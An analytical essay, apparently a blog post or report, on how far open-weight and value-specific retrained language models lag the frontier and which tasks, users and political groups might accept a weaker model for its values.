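A model that lags by a fairly short time can still fail completely at the hardest tasks. Kimi K3 was 95 days behind on Raschka's index at release. But in the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), it did not gain full control of the target program in any of 41 exercises, while the strongest closed models did so in an average of 20. The testers had switched off the closed models' safeguards, so ordinary customers could not have got the same results from them.

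Whether the lag is shrinking depends on how it is measured. Cloutier and colleagues timed how quickly open models matched the first closed model of each new kind. Open models took 8.5 months to match o1-preview, the first model to reason at length before answering, and 4.8 months to pass Claude Opus 4.5, which many regard as the first reliable agent. But the average lag measured by Epoch AI grew from three months between 2023 and October 2025 to four months in early 2026. Both findings can be right, because the frontier keeps advancing while open developers try to match a landmark model.

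Mozilla also estimated that open models' horizons double every 3.9 months, compared with 5.5 for closed models. If both rates held, the ratio of 1.74 would fall to 1 in about eleven months. I would not plan around this extrapolation. Doubleword's *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026* (2026) extended a similar trend line, partly in jest, and projected a lag of zero for the same day that Raschka measured a lag of 93 days.

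### The values of the leading open models

The lag is three months only for someone content with the values of Kimi K3.1 Pro as Moonshot published it. Most of the strongest open-weight models are Chinese, and they already carry values of their own. In an earlier evaluation, CAISI warned of censorship in DeepSeek's models, which matters to a user whose dissent concerns Chinese politics.

The leading open models may suit a Christian slightly better than American models do. The Star reported that Qwen and DeepSeek narrowly beat American models on Gloo's benchmark of Christian values. Gloo's chairman, Pat Gelsinger, said none of them came close to the company's own flagship model. He has a product to sell, but his claim is believable because Gloo trains its models towards the values it tests for. Anyone who wants more than a slight improvement will probably need a retrained model.

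### The extra lag of a retrained model

The frontier keeps moving while a model is being retrained. A fine-tune's lag at release is its base model's lag at release, plus the time its makers took, plus the effect of any ability lost in retraining. Suppose a religious group had started work on Kimi K3.1 Pro the day its weights came out, and needed 90 days to retrain and test it without losing any ability. Its model would be released 154 days behind the frontier, or about five months, a ratio of 1.9. If the group then issued a new version once a year, its members' lag would grow from five months to seventeen before each replacement, and would average eleven.

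Real groups often start with much smaller models. Featherless' *rhemabible/BibleAI* (2026) describes a model for questions about the Bible and theology. It appeared on Featherless, a hosting service, on 15 April 2026, only 13 days after Google released the largest model in the same Gemma 4 family. But its makers used a version with 7.9 billion parameters, less than a hundredth of the size of Amazon's Ergo. Featherless' *openscriptura/qwen3-8b-reformed-pt-br-v0.1* (2026) describes a model for Reformed Protestants in Brazil, made in response to the religious neutrality of general models. It came out in June 2026 and was built on an equally small model that Alibaba had released more than a year earlier. Both are mainly study aids, so their makers may not have needed a more capable model.

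A model from Qatar allows a fuller comparison because its makers had money and published detailed results. *Fanar 2.0* (Abbas, Ahmad and colleagues, March 2026) presents Fanar-27B, a model built for Arab and Muslim users. The examples that accompany its content filter show its values. The team marks an answer as culturally misaligned if it says that sex before marriage is a personal choice, or tells someone whose parents disapprove of their way of life that it is fine to keep their distance.

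The team started with Gemma 3 27B, which Google released in March 2025. They continued its pretraining on about 120 billion tokens, then trained it on nearly four million example answers and 280,000 pairs of better and worse answers. They compared the result with other open models, including Google's chat version of the same base model.

| Test | Fanar-27B | Google's Gemma 3 27B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
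| Arabic cultural alignment | 4.32 | 3.34 | 3.49 |
| General knowledge in Arabic | 74.7% | 72.2% | 73.1% |
| Conversation in English | 6.12 | 7.24 | 7.58 |
| Competition mathematics (AIME 2024) | 23.3% | 40.0% | 76.7% |

Fanar scored highest of the ten models on the cultural test, although its own team wrote that test. It also scored slightly higher than Google's version on knowledge in Arabic. But it was worse at English conversation, and it solved 7 of the 30 mathematics problems, while Google's version solved 12.

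Claude Opus 4.6, which was on sale when Fanar came out, scored 92% when CAISI tested it on a mock version of the same competition. The problems were different, so the scores are not exactly comparable, but that can't explain a gap of nearly 70 points. DeepSeek V4 Pro, an open-weight model that came out about a month after Fanar, scored 97% on the mock version. The best open-weight models had nearly caught up on this kind of problem, but Fanar, an open model with Arab values, was still far behind.

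Fanar must be more than a year behind the frontier in mathematics, because it did worse than a model Google had published twelve months earlier, and the best closed models were already ahead of that one. It may not be as far behind in other areas. The team compared it only with open models, and it could well be ahead of the closed frontier on Arab culture.

Fanar probably lagged more because of its starting point than because of a shortage of computers, since the team had 256 high-end chips. The team built on the pretrained version of Gemma, so it had to redo the post-training that Google had already done. Qwen3-32B, which is only slightly larger and nearly as old, solved more than three times as many of the problems as Fanar. Starting from Qwen3-32B would have helped if the team could have changed its values without undoing the rest of its post-training.

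Training a model from scratch can leave it even further behind. Swiss public institutions trained Apertus this way and published its data, code and weights. In *Has Swiss AI model Apertus lived up to the hype?* (Ibrahim, 2026), Federico Magnolfi, who likes Apertus and works at a company that uses it, said the first version was around two years behind the best American models at launch. At the doubling rate used above, a model two years behind can handle tasks only about a twentieth as long, though few trends can be trusted over so long a period. Version 1.5 has narrowed the gap. Apertus's distinctive values, such as transparency and respect for copyright, are mostly about how to build a model, and they limit the data it can learn from. Imanol Schlag, one of the project's leaders, said in EPFL's *Apertus 1.5* (2026) that it is not trying to compete with private companies' frontier models.

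## For which tasks is a lagging model good enough?

A model a year behind the frontier is still good enough for many jobs. A parent who wants a bedtime story that fits the family's religion needs little capability and cares a lot about values, so they have a good reason to use a weaker model with the right values. A business moving its customer database to a new server needs far more capability and mostly doesn't care about the model's values on topics like marriage, so it has almost no reason to make the same choice.

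It also matters whether other people's models affect the result. In a threshold task, such as translating a grandmother's letters, a model is either good enough or not, whatever models other people use. In a contest task, the result depends on how one's model compares with other people's. When two AI agents haggle over a used car, for example, the buyer pays more if the seller's agent improves.

When a task only requires a fixed level of ability, a lag just delays when open models can do it. Suppose closed models first become good enough at such a task in January, and open models are eight months behind. Users of open models can then do the task from September onward. In a contest, however, the lag is a disadvantage for as long as it lasts. Someone who uses an open model to negotiate against a user of the best closed model will still be eight months behind in September, and a year later too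 if the lag hasn't changed.

### Eight tasks compared

The table rates eight tasks for a hypothetical user whose preferred model is about a year behind the best closed ones. The ratings are rough judgements, and every task includes easy and hard cases.

| Task | Capability needed | Influence of the model's values | Kind of task | Is the lagging model good enough? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moral advice | Moderate | Very large | Threshold | Usually |
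| Companionship | Moderate | Large | Threshold | Usually |
| Teaching children | Moderate | Large | Mostly threshold | Usually, if someone checks the facts |
| News summaries | Low to moderate | Large | Threshold | Usually |
| Coding | High | Mostly small | Mostly threshold | For routine work |
| Legal drafting | High | Moderate | Both | For simple documents |
| Negotiation | Depends on the other side | Moderate | Contest | Only against an equally weak agent |
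| Running an organisation's agents | Very high | Large | Both | Rarely |

Moral advice is the task for which a lagging model is most likely to be good enough. The model has to understand a situation and apply a tradition to it sensibly, which very small models do badly. The Bible assistant that lists verses instead of explaining Psalm 23 wouldn't help a couple close to divorce even if its developer allowed it to try. Once a model can do this, extra capability probably matters less than the right outlook. A Muslim teenager whose parents disapprove of her way of life may well get advice that suits her better from Fanar than from a more capable model.

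A companion needs some of the same understanding and must also remember what the user told it last month. Its values matter because the user encounters them every day, often without asking for advice.

A nine-year-old learning fractions doesn't need a frontier model, and many parents care more about how a tutor handles evolution, sex or their country's past than about how advanced it is. But a child is unlikely to catch a factual mistake, so a tutor needs to be more reliable than the simple lessons suggest. And when pupils compete for a fixed number of places at a school, a better tutor for one child lowers another child's chances.

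Summarising the news takes modest skill. A model's values show in what it selects and what it puts first. A summary of a rail strike can open with the stranded passengers or with the drivers' pay, and be accurate either way.

In coding, a model's capability matters much more than its values, because a program usually works or it doesn't, and its users rarely care about the outlook of the model that wrote it. At the rates of progress described earlier, a model twelve months behind the frontier can handle tasks only about a quarter as long as frontier models can. That is enough for fixing a web page but not enough for rebuilding a bank's payment system.

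Legal drafting includes both kinds of task. A simple will only has to be valid and state what the person wants. A settlement with a company whose lawyers use the best available model is a contest, and if the weaker model misreads a clause, its user could lose the whole case.

Running an organisation's agents is the hardest task for those whose values differ from those of frontier models. A Catholic hospital or a trade union that gives its hiring, purchasing and correspondence to agents needs them to work for hours without losing track and to make hundreds of small decisions as the organisation would. It can use a frontier model with someone else's defaults or a weaker model with its own, and neither will do the job properly.

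### What people use weaker models for

Usage data give some evidence about where the thresholds lie. *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) studies OpenRouter, a marketplace through which app developers send requests to hundreds of models. OpenRouter sorts a random sample of requests into categories such as programming, law and role-play, and publishes how much text each model handled in each category. The researchers matched the models to their scores on Artificial Analysis' index of general capability. Models with scores accounted for 87% of the text. The researchers then averaged the scores within each category, weighting each model by its usage.

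In the 30 days to 6 December 2025, the models used for programming had an average index score of 0.51, compared with 0.47 for science, 0.37 for trivia and 0.32 for translation. The best model available scored above 0.7. GPT-4, which had led the index two years earlier, scored 0.24, so the typical translation came from a model closer to GPT-4 than to the best one available. Much weaker models also dominated role-play.

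Programmers had a lot to gain from capability, but they usually used models less capable than the best. Programming's average was about midway between translation's average and the best model's score, so Demirer and colleagues' description of programming as relying on models close to the frontier is true only by comparison. Across all categories, about nine-tenths of the text came from models that scored 0.6 or less. Demand was also not concentrated on the most capable models in records from Microsoft's cloud service, whose customers are probably more established companies.

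*State of AI* (Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues, 2025) examined how people used open-weight models on the same marketplace. About 52% of the text was role-play, which covers interactive stories, games, conversations with fictional characters and adult material. Programming came second, at 15–20%. Closed models' share of all role-play fell from about 70% in May 2025 to 42% by late that year, when open models from outside China had 43%.

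These figures come from a narrow sample. A Google text classifier labelled about one request in 400, using at most the first 1,000 characters, and only for customers who had agreed to share data in return for a discount. These customers probably care more than most about price. The marketplace also has no record of models that people run on their own computers, where they might seek a good deal of private moral or religious advice.

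Role-play use is an imperfect measure of demand for models with other values. Aubakirova and colleagues think open models do well at role-play partly because they have fewer content filters, but fewer filters don't amount to a different set of values. The data suggest that many people will accept a weaker model if it behaves as they want, though low prices would produce much the same pattern.

The evidence from 2026 is thinner. Sacra's investor research piece *OpenRouter growing 29% MoM at $140M/year* (2026) reports that developers have been replacing frontier models with cheaper open ones for easier tasks. We would expect this if open models were already good enough for those tasks.

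The best open models lag by less than a year even on harder tests, so by now they should have passed every threshold that any model had passed in December 2025. A retrained model may not have, because its makers often start from a small or old model. But a score of 0.32 is low, and many retrained models could probably reach it.

### Why usage is a poor guide to what serves people

Usage shows what people accept at a given price, which may differ from the quality a task needs. In Demirer and colleagues' data, open models cost about 87% less than closed ones of the same capability, so a developer may knowingly accept a worse translation to save money. Developers in the same data paid an average of $1.40 per million input tokens for search-engine marketing and $0.16 for legal work, but this doesn't show that marketing needs a more capable model than law does.

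The person who depends on a model often didn't choose it. OpenRouter's customers are mainly app developers, and someone who uses a translation app may not know which model it uses. That person also can't easily judge the translation, since people who need a Korean contract translated generally can't read Korean.

Low usage is just as hard to interpret. Businesses may avoid an open model that would serve them well because they don't know the brand, worry about privacy or want customer support.

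A dissenter could also split the work, taking moral questions to one model and accounting to another. But this relies on people switching models between tasks, which companies rarely do. In Microsoft's data from mid-2025, about half of firms used a single model in a given month, and most of the others gave more than 90% of their work to one model. These firms weren't choosing models for their moral outlook, though, and individuals may be more flexible.

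### Bargaining with a weaker agent

In December 2025, Anthropic tested a contest task by giving people agents of unequal ability. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes a classified-ads market for 69 employees at its San Francisco office, each with $100 to spend. Claude asked them what they wanted to sell and buy, at what prices and in what style, and their answers became their agents' instructions. The agents then posted listings, made offers and closed deals on the company's Slack without consulting their owners.

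The company ran four versions of the market at once. In two, every agent was Claude Opus 4.5, then its frontier model. In the other two, each person had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, its smallest model. One of the all-Opus markets was real. Its agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and the employees brought in their belongings to exchange.

In the mixed markets, people completed about two more deals each with Opus than with Haiku. Across the 161 items that sold in at least two of the four markets, an Opus seller got $2.68 more for the same item on average, and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less. The average price was $20.05, so either advantage was worth 12–13% of a typical deal. In one case, the same buyer paid the same seller $65 for a broken folding bike when Opus was selling, and $38 when Haiku was.

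An item was about seven percentage points more likely to sell if Opus offered it, but the difference was not statistically significant. Anthropic warns that the estimated price effects may be too high, because the agents chose which deals to pursue and Opus may have found better opportunities.

The people with weaker agents did not seem to notice. On a scale from 1 to 7, where 4 meant fair to both sides, participants rated Opus's deals 4.05 on average and Haiku's 4.06. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred the set of deals Opus made for them and 11 preferred Haiku's, a split that could easily be due to chance. A dissenter who is happy with a weaker agent may therefore be losing money through it.

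Some employees told their agents to bargain hard, but this didn't seem to help. Those agents were not significantly more likely to sell an item, and they did not buy at lower prices. They sold items for about $6 more, but nearly all of that came from the higher asking prices the employees had set.

*Project Deal* compared a large and a small model, both closed and both trained by Anthropic. It is good evidence that capability matters in bargaining, but it can't show how an open model like Kimi would fare against Claude. The participants were also volunteers trading with colleagues, and one asked for an agent that wouldn't come across as a haggler. Weak agents might lose more in a market of strangers and companies.

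Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Automated but Risky Game*, had nine models bargain with one another in simulated sales of cars, electronics and homes. Both agents knew the retail price, but only the seller knew the wholesale cost, and the buyer had a budget. To estimate the cost of using a weaker agent, the researchers first had DeepSeek-R1 bargain with a copy of itself, then replaced one side with a weaker model.

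| Weaker model | Extra paid when it was the buyer | Lower price received when it was the seller |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 2.09% | 14.13% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 2.09% | 7.62% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 1.10% | 6.94% |

These figures cover only the 39 negotiations that ended in a deal for every pair of models. The average price was more than $1.4 million, so expensive homes affect the figures far more than phones do. On a purchase of that size, 2% is nearly $30,000. A weak seller's profit would fall by a larger percentage than the price, since the seller's costs stay the same.

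Small models also made cruder mistakes. As a buyer, Qwen2.5-7B went over its budget 11.8% of the time, compared with 1.7% for DeepSeek-R1. An agent that can't keep to a budget isn't fit to bargain, however weak its opponent. A dissenting model therefore has to be basically reliable before it can compete.

DeepSeek-R1, the stronger model in this comparison, is open-weight, while GPT-3.5 is closed, so the losses came from using a weak model rather than an open one. The results still matter to many dissenters because the religious models described earlier have four to eight billion parameters, about the size of Qwen2.5-7B. However, the makers of those religious models started from newer and better models and never intended them for bargaining.

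### Ability, temperament and numbers

*Agentic Inequality* (Sharp, Bilgin and colleagues, 2026) divides these differences into whether people can use agents at all (availability), how good their agents are (quality) and how many they can run (quantity). The paper argues that agents differ from earlier technologies partly because they compete directly with one another on their users' behalf. Quality covers intelligence, speed, reliability, tool use and disposition, which is how an agent tends to behave. An aggressive agent, for example, might do well in a negotiation and badly in customer service.

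If disposition is part of a model's quality, values can affect who wins. Suppose a Quaker has an agent that refuses to bluff. It may get worse prices than an equally intelligent agent that bluffs, and the Quaker may accept that loss for the sake of honesty. If the honest agent is also a year out of date, its owner loses more money. Only this additional loss is a reason to complain about the available models, because a frontier model with Quaker values would refuse to bluff too.

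Sharp and colleagues cite evidence that several limited agents can outperform one better agent, especially if they differ from one another. Adding many near-copies helps little. At an 87% discount, a user could run seven or eight open models for the price of one closed model of the same ability. A car buyer, for example, might save more by having eight agents each ask a different dealer for a price than by having one more capable agent haggle with a single dealer.

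Sharp and colleagues also think that a cheap, good-enough tier of agents could handle most everyday work, provided the gains from premium models diminish. They discuss a proposal called universal basic agency, which would entitle everyone to agents of sufficient quality even if other people had better ones. Such a baseline could work well for filling in forms or claiming benefits, but it would need constant revision for bargaining, because an agent that was good enough last year may lose to a newer one bought by the other side.

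### Persuasion is less dependent on the frontier

Persuasion is also a contest, because campaigns compete for the same voters and charities for the same donors. But model size matters less here than one might expect. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments in which almost 77,000 British adults talked with one of 19 models. Each model tried to persuade the person to agree with a position on one of 707 political issues. People rated their agreement from 0 to 100 before and after, and the researchers measured the effect against a control group that had no persuasive conversation.

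| Change | Effect on persuasion, in points |
|---|---|
| Ten times as much training compute, all models | +1.59 |
| Ten times as much training compute, identical post-training | +1.83 |
| GPT-4o of March 2025 instead of August 2024 | +3.50 |
| Open models with replies chosen by a reward model | +2.32 |
| Open models fine-tuned on persuasive conversations | +0.26 (not significant) |
| Telling the model to argue with facts and evidence | +2.29 |
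| Personalising the argument | +0.43 |

The two versions of GPT-4o were probably the same size and differed in their post-training. That difference had a larger effect than a hundredfold increase in compute, which adds 3.19 points according to the researchers' trend line. Among models with their developers' own post-training, the researchers found no reliable benefit from size.

The reward model in the table was a copy of GPT-4o that the researchers trained on 56,283 conversations to predict how much a reply would change someone's mind. At each turn, the persuading model wrote at least 12 possible replies, and the system sent the one predicted to change the person's mind most. This raised the effect of Llama 3.1 8B, an open model small enough to run on a laptop, from about 6 points to 9. It was then at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, although the March 2025 version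 had an effect of nearly 12 points.

That result slightly overstates the small model's ability, since a closed model selected its replies. A dissenting group trying to do the same independently would need an open reward model and tens of thousands of conversations with real people to train it on. The prompt is easier to copy, since anyone can tell a model to argue with facts and evidence. On average, this helped the open models almost as much as the reward model did.

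Both methods seem to work largely by increasing the number of factual claims in a conversation, but they also tended to make those claims less accurate. When the March 2025 version of GPT-4o was instructed to use facts, only 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. A group that values honesty may not want to use these methods.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) provides further evidence that the number of claims matters. Frontier models shifted opinions 4.6 points more than elite competitive debaters, who included four world champions. The models made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers limited a model to the debaters' typing speed and message length, it made about 12 claims and did no better than debaters who had received extra coaching.

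Producing many relevant claims quickly doesn't obviously require a frontier model. The evidence for this is indirect because the 2026 experiments used only closed models. Neither study had two models argue opposite sides to the same person, which would be the real test of how models compete.

Persuasion also wears off. Five to ten months after the conversations, the models' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. Being able to afford frequent conversations may therefore help a campaign more than having slightly better arguments, and open models are cheap to run.

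Users of an open model also can't lose access to it because its supplier dislikes their cause. In the 2026 paper, Hackenburg and colleagues warn that suppliers of persuasive models could gain influence by deciding which positions the models will argue for, even if every customer has equal access. For now, the risk looks small for ordinary politics, since the leading models in the Swedish study wrote most of the one-sided texts the researchers requested. It would be larger for a movement the suppliers considered extreme.

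### Do standards rise with the frontier?

One objection to a fixed threshold is that people's standards rise as the best models improve. In Demirer and colleagues' data, the median capability score, weighted by use, rose from 0.30 in January 2025 to 0.44 in December. The average price per token stayed about the same, so people mostly moved to better models instead of paying less for the old ones. None of the ten most popular models in December had come out by February. If standards always rise as fast as the frontier, a model with a constant lag will never meet them.

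However, people will switch to a better model at the same price even if the old one was good enough. They switched slowly for tasks where they had less to gain. The average score for translation at the end of 2025 was only just above the January median for all tasks, and trivia and marketing apps were not yet using the newest version of the model they used most.

Some standards rise for good reasons. If opposing lawyers start checking every citation with a frontier model, a brief that was acceptable last year may now lose. Standards could also rise when an employer sees what the best models produce and expects similar work from everyone. The objection is correct in these cases, because competition has turned a threshold task into a contest.

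Moral advice and companionship are much less affected by other people having better models. A couple's marriage counselling doesn't get worse when another couple has a cleverer counsellor. The first couple may still become dissatisfied once they know what the other couple has, and go back to the secular assistant. The dissenting model would then lose users, but that wouldn't show that its advice had stopped being good enough.

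### Value judgements inside technical work

According to the table, values matter little in most coding, but one might object that agents make value judgements throughout technical work. Pattison, Boulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure*, point out that agents choose among options, decide when to act and weigh trade-offs for their users, which simple scripts cannot do. For example, an agent building a clinic's appointment system has to decide who gets a cancelled slot and whether parents can see their teenage daughter's bookings. The software would work whatever the agent decided, but patients might be furious about its decision on parents' access.

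*Project Deal* gives a harmless example of an agent filling in what its owner had left out. The interviews took less than ten minutes, and the agents couldn't ask questions later. One agent guessed its owner's taste correctly but bought him a snowboard identical to the one he already had. If agents fill gaps with their own moral assumptions in the same way, a dissenter can't escape a frontier model's values just by restricting it to technical jobs.

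People with different values would make most technical decisions the same way, or wouldn't care about them. A socialist and a traditionalist Christian wouldn't disagree about how a program should sort a list of names. Disputed decisions are often easy to find and change. A user can tell the agent in one sentence whether parents may see their children's bookings, and check the result in a minute.

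This reply works only if someone can foresee the decisions or inspect them afterwards. The pastor, for example, never saw the speakers the assistant passed over. An organisation that runs on agents would face thousands of choices like that, such as whom to hire, what to buy and which letters to answer. It couldn't write a rule for each one, and a model that shared its values but was a year behind might not be able to do the work.

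## Who chooses a weaker model for its values?

People whose values differ from those of the leading models have to decide how much capability they would give up for a model that agrees with them. Suppose a user puts a weight of a on each point of capability and a weight of b on each point of agreement with the model's values. If the two models cost the same, the user should switch to the dissenting one when

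b × (gain in agreement) > a × (loss of capability)

Suppose a dissenting model offers a gain of 1 in value fit and a loss of 20 points in capability. A hypothetical role-player, who writes stories with a chatbot, has a = 1 (the weight on capability) and b = 30 (the weight on values). A programmer has the same b but a = 5, because the programmer's work depends more on the model's capability.

| User | Benefit of switching | Cost if the loss is 20 points | Cost if the loss is 40 points |
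|---|---|---|---|
| Role-player | 30 | 20 (switches) | 40 (stays) |
| Programmer | 30 | 100 (stays) | 200 (stays) |

If the loss doubles because closed developers have pulled ahead, both users choose the leading model, even though neither has changed their views.

Dividing both sides by a shows that only the ratio of b to a matters. With a gain of 1, a user switches when b/a is larger than the loss of capability. The role-player has a ratio of 30 and will accept any loss below 30 points. The programmer's ratio is 6. A second programmer who found the leading model's values intolerable, with a b of 120, would have a ratio of 24 and would switch at a loss of 20 points.

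These weights are invented, and real preferences are unlikely to be so regular. In a task that requires a minimum level of capability, for example, losing the first few points may make no difference, while losing the next few may make the output unusable.

Open models are also much cheaper. Suppose the dissenting model saves each user $25 a month, and each dollar counts for one point. The role-player's benefit rises to 55, which outweighs even the 40-point loss, while the programmer still stays. But a role-player who didn't care about values at all would also switch if the loss were 20 points, because the savings are worth 25. So usage figures alone can't show whether people chose an open model for its values or its price.

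The saving mostly goes to developers, who pay by the amount of text. Someone who uses the free version of ChatGPT saves nothing by switching to an open model, and might have to pay a hosting company or buy a better computer to run it.

The rule predicts that dissenting models will keep users who have strong convictions or modest needs, while dissenters who do demanding work will use models whose values they reject. As the capability gap widens, the users with the lowest ratios leave first, so those who remain will tend to hold stronger views or need less from the model. The same person can also choose different models for different tasks. The pastor might use a weaker model for sermon illustrations but not for the parish accounts.

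All this assumes that people can tell what they gain and lose by choosing a weaker model for its values. The participants in Anthropic's classified-ads market didn't notice when they had the weaker agent, so some users will underestimate how much capability they are giving up. Others have never noticed that their assistant has an outlook, so they will underestimate the benefit of choosing one with different values.

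### Party, income and education

About half of American adults use chatbots, and Republicans and Democrats are almost equally likely to do so. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026), a Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 adults conducted in February, found that 49% of Republicans and 50% of Democrats ever use one, counting independents with the party they lean towards. Use varies much more by income, from 41% of lower-income adults to 66% of upper-income adults.

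A breakdown by religion would be more useful, because the leading models offer the least choice on religion. Pew weights its results by panel members' religious affiliation, but its published tables don't break down chatbot use by religion or education.

Dissenters can also refuse to use any chatbot, an option the rule leaves out. If many conservatives were doing this, the party figures should differ. Pew asked non-users about five possible reasons for not using chatbots, and 60% gave lack of interest as a major reason, 54% privacy and 45% doubts about accuracy. None of the five was about the values in a chatbot's answers, though some people who doubt the accuracy may be objecting to bias.

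People with strong political views don't seem to avoid chatbots either. The Reuters Institute found that people at the political extremes were more likely to use chatbots for news, with 16% of those on the far left and 15% of those on the far right doing so. It attributes this partly to their greater interest in news. In Britain, Labour supporters use AI assistants more than supporters of any other major party, according to City AM's *Labour voters lead AI adoption as public remains split on impact*.

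American Democrats use AI at work more than Republicans do. Bloom and Makridis analysed 34,749 responses from Gallup's panel of American workers in 2024 and 2025 for *The Politics of AI* (2026). In the last quarter of 2025, 27.8% of Democrats and 22.5% of Republicans used AI at least a few times a week. Over the whole period the gap was 4.8 percentage points, and it fell to a statistically insignificant 0.8 after controlling for education.

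Education accounts for about 4 points of the 4.8-point gap between Democrats and Republicans in frequent AI use. About 57% of the Democrats had a college degree, compared with 30% of the Republicans, and workers with a degree were 16.2 points more likely to use AI often than those who had never been to college. That 27-point difference in degrees produces a gap of about 4.4 points. Republicans were somewhat more likely to have attended college without finishing a four-year degree, which reduces the gap by about 0.4 points.

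When Bloom and Makridis then compared people with similar backgrounds in the same kinds of job and industry, Democrats were 2.1 points less likely than Republicans to use AI often.

These results count against the idea that conservatives avoid AI because they dislike its politics. Bloom and Makridis cite evidence that Americans in both parties see popular AI systems as leaning left, so many Republicans probably use them despite seeing that lean.

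But neither survey shows whether people would choose a model for its values. Pew asked whether people used chatbots and Gallup asked how often they used AI at work, but neither offered a choice between models with different values. We would see equal use if dissenters didn't mind the leading models' values, or if they minded a great deal but couldn't do their jobs without those models, as the rule predicts for people like the programmer. To tell which explanation is right, researchers would have to offer people two equally good models with different values, then make the preferred one gradually worse and record when they gave it up.

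Many conservatives may not mind the opinions of leading chatbots. Axios (2026) reports that OpenAI's reputation score was 12 points higher among Republicans than among Democrats this year, up from 1 point in 2024. But a company's reputation depends on much more than its chatbot's opinions, and the shift followed a change of government.

### Who uses Grok

Grok offers better evidence because it has distinctive politics and a sizeable user base. In Pew's survey, 8% of adults said they used it, compared with 44% for ChatGPT. Grok use was 11% among men and 4% among women (Pew Research Center, *Men are more likely than women to report using Gemini*, 2026). It was highest among people in their thirties and forties, at 10%, and lowest among those 65 and over, at 3% (Pew Research Center, *ChatGPT tops the list of chatbots Americans use, across age groups*, 2026).

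Pew did not publish Grok's users by party, but its other figures limit how many Republican chatbot users could be using it. Republicans and those who lean Republican made up 45% of the weighted sample, and 49% of them used chatbots, so Republican chatbot users were about 22% of all adults. Even if every Grok user were in that group, 64% of the group would not use Grok, the big-brand chatbot with the most conservative reputation.

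Political consultants are a harder test, since they presumably have stronger convictions than most people. The American Association of Political Consultants surveyed 213 of its members in March 2026, and its report, *Artificial Intelligence in Political Consulting* (2026), shows which tools they used for work.

| Tool | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 77% | 67% |
| Gemini | 48% | 56% |
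| Claude | 45% | 34% |
| Microsoft Copilot | 16% | 33% |
| Grok | 5% | 25% |

With about 96 consultants from each party, the gaps for ChatGPT and Claude could be due to chance, but the gap for Grok almost certainly isn't. Campaigns & Elections' *A New Survey Reveals How Campaign Pros Are Actually Using AI* reports an even wider gap among campaign professionals, with about 45% of Republicans and 4% of Democrats using Grok. That survey had only 68 respondents, according to *The partisan divide in campaign AI use*, so the 4% can be only one or two people.

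The surveys disagree about which party's supporters favor ChatGPT. The smaller one found that mainly Republicans used it, while AAPC's found it slightly more popular with Democrats. In a consumer survey by the market-research firm EMI Research Solutions, 56% of Republicans and 51% of Democrats had used it recently. A partisan split among users therefore looks solid for Grok but doubtful for ChatGPT.

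Grok's greater popularity among men explains very little of the gap in its use between Republicans and Democrats. In Bloom and Makridis's data, 60% of Republican workers were men, compared with 46% of Democrats. If Grok use depended only on sex, at the rates Pew found for men and women, about 8% of Republicans and 7% of Democrats would use it.

The gap could still have causes other than values. Grok is part of Musk's social network X, so people who use X for work will come across it more. Copilot has a party gap nearly as large as Grok's, and hardly anyone thinks of it as the conservative choice. Perhaps more of the Republican consultants work at firms that already buy Microsoft's software.

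Values may explain Grok's popularity with Republican consultants, but only a quarter of them used it, while two-thirds used ChatGPT. Under the rule, the demands of their work would explain this. Of all the consultants surveyed, 66% reported problems with accuracy, more than reported any other problem. Republican consultants also have less to gain from switching because the leading closed models will write a partisan speech when asked.

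All these surveys took place before Grok 4.6 reached the frontier in August 2026. They mostly show how willing people were to use a Grok that was probably weaker than its rivals, which makes them more relevant to lagging models. If Grok's share among conservatives rises sharply in the next round of surveys, its earlier lag probably kept some conservatives from using it.

Lack of awareness is only part of the explanation. Morning Consult's *Our Best Intel* reports that awareness of Grok rose by 7.5 points to about 38%, while active use rose by only 1.5 points. The pattern for DeepSeek is much the same.

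Grok's users also don't seem to be choosing a weaker model because they are short of money. Epoch AI found that 56% of them lived in households earning at least $100,000, about the same share as Gemini users. The share was 80% among Claude users and 50% among American adults.

Many people don't choose their model. The Democratic National Committee bars its staff from using ChatGPT and Claude but allows Gemini, because it works well with the committee's existing tools, according to Axios' *GOP campaigns go all-in on AI* (2026). A staff member who prefers Claude's values can't choose it for work. People who search the web have even less choice. In the poll reported in *Who's Asking AI About the 2026 Election?* (2026), 15% of registered voters said they were likely to ask a chatbot about candidates, but 62% planned to use Google Search, which often puts an AI summary above the results. Few of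 them will have chosen Google for the values of the model that writes those summaries.

### Why customers stay with closed models

Switching models takes effort, which the rule has so far ignored. Nagle and Yue (2025) found this in *The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy*, using data from OpenRouter, the marketplace described earlier. Closed models handled 80% of the text on average and earned more than 95% of the revenue, although they cost about six times as much as open ones. Their advantage on the main benchmarks was only about 10%, and open models usually caught up within three to six months.

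Many customers were paying for a closed model when an open one was cheaper and scored better on the same benchmarks. Nagle and Yue calculated that average prices would fall by more than 70% if all of these customers moved to the better open model. Scaling up from OpenRouter, which handles just under 1% of the market, they estimated that the switch would have saved about $24.8 billion in 2025. Other methods gave estimates from $20 billion to $48 billion.

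Nagle and Yue suggest that switching costs, brand loyalty, lack of information and distrust of foreign models may keep people using their current models. A firm that has spent months adjusting its prompts for Claude would have to retest everything on Kimi. Its managers may not know that a better open model came out last week, or may not want to send customers' records to a Chinese model even if an American company hosts it. Nagle and Yue could not determine how much each of these factors matters.

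The rule should also count friction, the effort of switching. If the role-player treats that effort as a 15-point loss, then switching loses 35 points, including the 20 for capability, and gains only 30, so the role-player stays. Friction can therefore keep people with a model whose values they dislike even when they would have accepted the loss of capability. It can also be large, since Nagle and Yue's customers would have saved money and gained capability by switching, and whatever held them back must have outweighed both.

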